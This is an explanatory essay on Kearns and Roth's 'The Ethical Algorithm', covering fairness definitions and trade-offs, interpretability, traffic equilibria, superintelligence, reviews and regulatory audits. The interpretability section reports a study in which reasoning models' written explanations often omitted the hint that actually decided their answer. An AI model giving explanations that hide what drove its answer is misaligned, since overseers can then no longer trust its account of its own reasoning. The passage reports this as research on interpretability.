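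False rejection rates are also hard to measure in small groups. The Brookings paper suggests that a lender could protect disabled Hispanic women over 55 from excessive false rejections. Suppose the records contain 20 creditworthy women in that group and the model rejected four of them. The measured rate is 20%, but with so few people the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way.

### How much accuracy fairness costs

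Kearns told his New York audience that nobody should expect fairness without some loss of accuracy. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found almost no loss in four settings. Their models selected people in Kansas for mental health outreach, apartment buildings in San Jose for safety inspections, students in El Salvador for help to stay in school, and American classroom projects for help with fundraising. Before any correction, the Kansas models found white people who needed help about 50% more often than non-white people who did. The researchers then set a separate cut-off for each group so that cases needing help had about the same chance of being found in every group. In all four settings, this changed the share of selected cases that needed help by no more than 1 percentage point.

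This finding fits the Circles and Squares example, where separate cut-offs also removed the trade-off. But it is least useful to a designer who cannot legally use separate cut-offs. It also comes from programmes that could help only a limited number of cases, whereas a lender has to decide on every loan application.

Later results vary widely. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports on models adjusted after training to narrow the gap in approval rates between groups. In one evaluation, three kinds of model each closed about 96% of the gap, but two lost about 15 points of accuracy while the third lost only one. On the COMPAS data, the loss was at most 3.5 points. On student data, one model lost accuracy and its gap widened.

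The loss of accuracy also depends on the definition of fairness. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) concludes from earlier research that statistical parity tends to reduce accuracy, whereas equalizing error rates often reduces it only slightly. The loss also seems to depend on how much fairness is required. When Kearns and Roth's team constrained one attribute at a time in their 2018 experiments, all four curves began with a steep drop in unfairness for little or no extra error, and further improvements added more error. Designers therefore have good reason to plot the curve, as the book recommends, before deciding that fairness would reduce accuracy too much.

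### Green's objection

Green accepts the mathematics behind the COMPAS dispute but thinks researchers draw the wrong lesson from it. They look at a single decision, such as whether to jail a defendant before trial, and treat everything around it as fixed, so the conflict between definitions of fairness looks like a limit on fairness itself. Green argues that the conflict arises because social inequality gives the groups different base rates, and that it does so much damage because the decision punishes people with high scores.

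Green's best argument is about a model that makes no mistakes. Such a model would satisfy both ProPublica's and Northpointe's definitions of fairness. But if Black defendants reoffend more often because of past and present discrimination, as Green argues, using the model would still send a larger share of them to jail.

Green proposes two kinds of reform. One reduces the differences between groups before the decision, for example through better access to education and housing. The other makes the decision less harmful, for example by offering high-risk defendants support instead of jailing them. Green applies the same reasoning to college admissions, the subject of Kearns's example. Governments could fund schools more equally and create more routes to a comfortable life without a degree.

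These reforms could do more than any constraint on a model, but many would take years, and colleges have to choose students in the meantime. Until base rates converge, someone must still decide which errors to equalize. Green still considers the mathematical definitions appropriate where the decision neither reflects nor worsens a social hierarchy.

Kearns and Roth partly concede this point in their 2020 summary. They describe fairness research as focusing "myopically on isolated machine learning problems" and call for more work on how algorithms change people's incentives and behaviour. That would widen the analysis, but it would not meet Green's demand to ask first whether an algorithm is the right reform at all.

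### Fairness definitions and language models

The definitions so far assume a model that makes one kind of decision about a known population. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that these definitions can't make a general-purpose language model fair. Such a model might edit emails, screen résumés and answer medical questions for users anywhere. Each use has its own population, groups to protect and definition of a mistake. Removing information about gender may help with a lending decision but ruin medical advice about pregnancy.

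Hiding protected attributes is even less practical here than in lending, because ordinary text is full of them. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. If a developer deletes "Portugal", the sentence no longer makes sense.

Kearns and Roth also warn that combining fair models can produce an unfair system. Suppose a company uses two screening models, each of which passes half the Circles and half the Squares, and hires only applicants who pass both. If the two models pass the same Circles but different Squares, the company hires half the Circles and no Squares.

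They acknowledge that their argument is not a mathematical proof and that new definitions might get around it. It also does not rule out the old definitions in narrow uses. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) uses closed language models, whose inner workings are not public, to classify people or texts. It applies standard definitions to the results, including equalized odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) measures the same kind of gaps between groups in language models' decisions.

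Fairness is harder to define for free text because text has no obvious equivalent of a false rejection. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) notes that the existing definitions of group fairness need numbers and don't suit long answers, so it compares the meanings of answers given to different groups. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) treats fair writing as a new task, in which the designer decides which effects of group membership on the text are acceptable and removes the others.

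In *Responsible AI in the generative era* (2023), Kearns wrote that some concerns about generative AI models were "new twists" on older ones such as fairness. After more than three years of working with Amazon, he and Roth wrote in Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the wild* that fairness definitions must suit the task and the available data. Anthis and colleagues likewise recommend testing language models in particular uses. An employer that screens résumés with a language model can still measure how often the model rejects qualified applicants from each group, but the result will reveal little about whether the same model's medical advice is fair.

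## Interpretability, the limits of the procedure, and the book's reception

When a lender's model rejects an applicant, the applicant may want to know why, even if the model rejects qualified people from every group at the same rate. The book's procedure can't yet turn that wish into a constraint, because nobody has defined interpretability in a way that a computer can measure. In their 2020 summary, Kearns and Roth list interpretability among the goals "awaiting the right definitions", and suggest that progress could be rapid once researchers work out what the word should mean.

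Kearns explained at Brookings that interpretability is difficult because it depends on who is observing the model. A data scientist can read a formula that means nothing to someone who struggles with numbers. Privacy doesn't have this problem, since epsilon is the same whoever reads the output. Kearns concluded that the missing research was mostly behavioural, a kind that computer scientists seldom do.

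People also want explanations for different purposes. Co-liberative Computing, a website that summarizes the book chapter by chapter, mentions counterfactual analysis, which looks for a change that would have reversed a decision. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that an extra $5,000 of income would have been enough for approval. That may be all the applicant needs, but it would tell a regulator little about how the model treats everyone else.

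### An experiment with apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did the kind of research Kearns had in mind. They argue that nobody can adjust or measure interpretability directly, and that a designer can only change features such as the number of inputs and then observe how people use the model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in all.

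In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Four groups of about 250 people each saw a different version of a pricing model, and a fifth group had no model. Two versions used only an apartment's floor area and number of bathrooms, while the other two used eight facts about it. One version of each kind showed the model's formula, including how much each fact added to the price, and the other showed only its predictions. All four versions gave identical predictions for every apartment, so only the presentation could explain differences in how people used them.

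After ten practice apartments, each participant worked through 12 new ones. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its formula, although following them more closely would have improved their estimates. On the two odd apartments, people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the model's mistake.

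A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. The other two experiments suggest that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the extra bathrooms. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, those with a formula became better at correcting the model's mistakes. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the formula's disadvantage almost disappeared.

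The participants were laypeople, and professionals who use a model every day might handle its formula better. But seeing the formula helped participants predict the model's output while making its mistakes harder for them to catch, so a single interpretability score would hide a conflict between two things designers want. Designers would have to choose a task, such as catching errors, and test people on it.

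Language models can explain their answers in ordinary words, but these explanations can leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. In the rest, a reader could follow every step without learning that the hint had decided the answer. A definition of interpretability therefore has to cover whether an explanation is true, as well as whether its audience can understand it.

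### When everyone takes the fastest road

The remedies for privacy and fairness change one model at a time. The book's third chapter is about harm caused by many people's combined choices. In his New York talk, Kearns said navigation apps help each driver find the best response to what the others are doing. This leads to a Nash equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by changing only their own route. He said the book has a simple example in which such selfish choices raise total driving time by 33%.

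A standard illustration with two roads produces that figure. The first road always takes 60 minutes. The second takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them do. If that share is *x*, the second road takes 60*x* minutes, which is less than 60 as long as anyone remains on the first. Drivers therefore keep switching until everyone is on the second road and takes 60 minutes. The average time for any split is

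60*x* · *x* + 60 · (1 − *x*) = 60(1 − *x* + *x*²)

The average travel time is lowest when *x* is one half. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take 60, for an average of 45. When drivers choose selfishly, the average is 60 minutes, a third longer.

Kearns and Roth imagine an app called Maxwell that coordinates routes to reduce drivers' combined travel time. To do this, it would have to send half the drivers down a 60-minute road while a 30-minute road was open to them. If Maxwell made drivers take turns, each would average 45 minutes and be better off than before. But anyone assigned the slow road could still save almost half an hour by ignoring the app, and better code can't remove that temptation. The review in strategy+business recounts that residents have also cheated, reporting nonexistent accidents to the navigation app Waze to keep traffic out of their neighbourhoods.

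Lam (2021), in *Book review*, objects that Kearns and Roth hold the amount of traffic constant, when better roads attract more drivers. This hardly matters in the two-road illustration. With 20% more drivers, Maxwell could send the same number as before down the 30-minute road and everyone else down the other, and the average would rise only to 47.5 minutes. The increase is small because the other road never slows down, however many people use it. On real roads, new traffic could cancel much more of the gain.

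Kearns applied the same reasoning to Facebook's news feed. Each user sees the political news they like, but the combined effect may be to worsen public debate. He suggested that Facebook could give users a slider to see more views they disagree with. Like Maxwell, the slider would work only if people chose to use it.

### Decisions to keep from algorithms

An audience member who worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked Kearns about algorithms in weapons. Kearns said he would be extremely cautious even if an algorithm could direct drone strikes perfectly, without harming any bystanders. He thought only a human being can accept moral responsibility for killing another. He credited the philosopher Michael Sandel, whose *What Money Can't Buy* argues that selling something can change its nature. Kearns thought that handing a decision to an algorithm could likewise change the nature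 of the decision.

The book's procedure cannot resolve this objection by adjusting a constraint, because constraints limit what a model does and Kearns's worry would remain whatever the model did. Kearns and Roth also admit, in a passage quoted in AI and Faith's *Book Reviews*, that if the algorithm really is more accurate, refusing to automate on principle "will result in the deaths of more innocent people".

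Dating may be another candidate besides war. Stewart Baker, who interviewed Kearns and Roth for a podcast, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ethical Algorithms* that people would react badly to a proposal to turn dating into a market, yet they accept dating algorithms, and perhaps they shouldn't.

Even where automation is acceptable, Kearns did not expect one algorithm to satisfy every value. More fairness can mean less accuracy. It can also mean less privacy, because checking for racial bias may require people to reveal their race. He told his audience that with enough constraints at once, "you might not be able to do anything useful with data".

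### Superintelligence

The last chapter also discusses what might happen if algorithms became far more capable. During the southern California wildfires of late 2017, Waze and Google Maps directed evacuees towards the fire because the roads there were empty. The apps found fast routes, as their designers intended, but nobody had programmed them to avoid fires. This is an example of the value alignment problem, the difficulty of making an algorithm's objective match what people want. A more powerful system could do much greater damage in the same way.

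Some researchers fear that an AI able to improve itself would become superintelligent very suddenly. According to Lam, Kearns and Roth respond that self-improvement might have diminishing returns, an argument that was new to Lam and seemed plausible.

A simple model shows how the growth of an AI's intelligence depends on the returns to research. Suppose an AI does research at a speed equal to its intelligence, *I*, and that *I* depends on *R*, the total research done so far. If *I* = *R*, every unit of research helps as much as the last, and intelligence grows exponentially. If *I* = √*R*, each unit helps less than the one before, and intelligence grows linearly. If returns increase even slightly, growth is faster than exponential. Even with *I* = √*R*, intelligence has no upper limit, so diminishing returns of that kind would give people more time to prepare but would not rule out superintelligence.

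In December 2019, Kearns told the Carnegie Council podcast that he and Roth were "not fearful of the singularity", and that people remain in control of algorithms because they design them. He granted in the same answer that people don't always understand how algorithms behave, but he didn't explain how they would keep control of one they didn't understand.

### What reviewers thought

The reviews are a few people's opinions and can't show what readers in general thought. Reviewers disagree about how hard the book is. Vern McKinley, reviewing it for the Cato Institute, liked the case studies but found the technical discussions "a tough climb at times". His review reflects this difficulty, since he never explains differential privacy and presents *k*-anonymity as an example of the book's solutions, although Kearns considers anonymization broken.

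Eric Gossett, writing in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*, thought readers could understand the main ideas without a degree in mathematics or computer science. Lam finished the book in about two hours and particularly liked its analogies for generative adversarial networks, which pit two neural networks against each other to produce realistic data. But Gossett teaches mathematics and Lam has a doctorate in computer science, so McKinley may be a better guide to how the book reads to a newcomer. Martin Peterson, in a passage from the journal *Prometheus* quoted by the bookseller Schweitzer, called the book "elegantly written, easy to read and full of entertaining examples".

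The ending also disappointed McKinley. He had expected a chapter or two to draw the argument together, but found about six pages that stop abruptly after recommending that designers look for solutions case by case. The advice follows from the book's argument, since the right definition and the right trade-off differ from one use to another, but it gives readers no general rule for choosing either.

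Other reviewers doubted that people could agree on what to put into the code. Rogobete, in *“The Ethical Algorithm” by Michael Kearns & Aaron Roth*, asked who would determine society's values, and whether designers would have to keep updating algorithms as those values changed. The AI and Faith reviewer was unconvinced that people could reach consensus on moral definitions, let alone quantitative ones. The procedure requires only a decision about a particular use, such as lending, not a consensus on fairness in general. But somebody needs the authority to make that decision, and Kearns admitted in New York that he had no great answer to who decides which group to protect and what counts as harm.

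Rogobete recommended the book to anyone interested in the subject, but thought that Kearns and Roth sometimes treat everything as a problem that computer science can at least try to fix. They are more modest in interviews. Kearns said on the Carnegie Council podcast that algorithms "cannot eradicate racism in society".

Baker had long suspected that much of the concern about biased algorithms was a way to introduce racial and gender quotas covertly. The interview left him more sceptical about claims of bias, though he noted that Kearns and Roth might not agree with how he put it. His suspicion fits statistical parity, which works much like a quota, better than it fits equal false rejection rates, which allow the groups' approval rates to differ.

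### Profits and audits

Theodore Kinni, reviewing the book for strategy+business, pointed out that its approach depends on companies knowing how to manage these trade-offs and on their leaders accepting lower profits. He left readers to judge how likely that was.

Kearns said at Brookings that if Google made sure its advertisements for well-paid technical jobs reached people of all races equally, it would predict clicks less accurately and earn less. Some companies may also prefer not to know about bias. Kearns and Roth met New York officials who were investigating allegations that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits. Roth said the officials believed that many lenders had the data to check for such bias but didn't want to look, because anything they found could come out in a lawsuit.

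In their policy paper for Brookings, Kearns and Roth therefore propose that regulators test companies' models themselves. A regulator's software would automatically and confidentially send carefully designed queries to a lender's model or an advertising platform and measure the results. They argue that regulators now mostly react. Newspapers had uncovered the privacy violations for which the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion, and the settlement relied on new procedures and committees, with almost no technical means of enforcement.

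Companies might object that such access would expose their trade secrets to competitors and help people game their systems. Kearns and Roth agree that general access would do both, so they would give access only to regulators and only for regulatory purposes. Financial regulators already see trading records detailed enough to reveal hedge funds' strategies, and can legally use those records only for regulation.

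A harder objection is that an audit may find a bias that no single model caused. In one study, Google showed advertisements for science and technology jobs to men more often than to women, partly because advertisers were willing to pay more for women's clicks. Kearns and Roth reply that measuring such a bias is the first step towards understanding it, even when it has no simple fix.

Kearns and Roth concede that regulators lack the expertise for this work, since few of their staff have trained in AI or computer science. They say there is "no viable alternative" to hiring people who have. This is a reason to try to hire them, but it doesn't explain how, and Roth said at the Brookings event that they had no silver bullet for doing so.

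Audits would partly answer Kinni's doubt, because a company could no longer avoid the issue by not looking for it. They would not make the company accept lower profits unless the law also set a maximum allowable gap. Kearns wanted regulators to be precise about this, so officials rather than executives would set that limit.

### Generative AI and the classroom

In an April 2024 interview with Penn Engineering, Kearns and Roth said that generative AI had made their approach harder to apply. A lender wants to predict who will repay, and its algorithm's objective is close to that. ChatGPT was trained on an equally precise objective, predicting the next word, but people use it for other purposes. Roth said that researchers often no longer had a clear measure of a good result.

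Kearns suggested separating the uses and setting requirements for each. A program that writes bedtime stories should produce no toxic language, he said, while a novelist might tolerate a good deal of it. This is the same case-by-case advice that disappointed McKinley, and it is easier to follow now that developers build many products for particular jobs, such as programming.

Kearns also thought the field had "lost some ground scientifically". Many developers relied on guardrail models, which monitor a conversation and intervene when they detect something toxic. A guardrail leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model, whereas the book's idea was to train it out. Kearns called the reliance on guardrails a step backward but attributed it to the technology being more powerful. Roth added that researchers did not know how to train a model that predicts words well and never produces toxic or biased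 text. He also said that finding privacy violations used to take some cleverness, but "now you can just talk to the model".

When discussing the older kind of model, Kearns was franker about the limits of group fairness than he had been in his 2019 talks. He expected most people to see the usual definitions of group fairness as necessary but not sufficient. If a lender wrongly rejects a creditworthy person, that person's only consolation is that the lender makes the same mistake just as often with people from other groups.

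The book's clearest practical legacy is in teaching. Kearns teaches Ethical Algorithm Design at Penn, a course for undergraduates and master's students that he describes as the technical version of the book. Students spend several weeks on the competing definitions of fairness and the algorithms that construct models along the trade-off curve. The book's influence on policy is harder to trace. The meeting about the Apple Card shows that officials were willing to talk to Kearns and Roth, but not that any regulator adopted their proposal.
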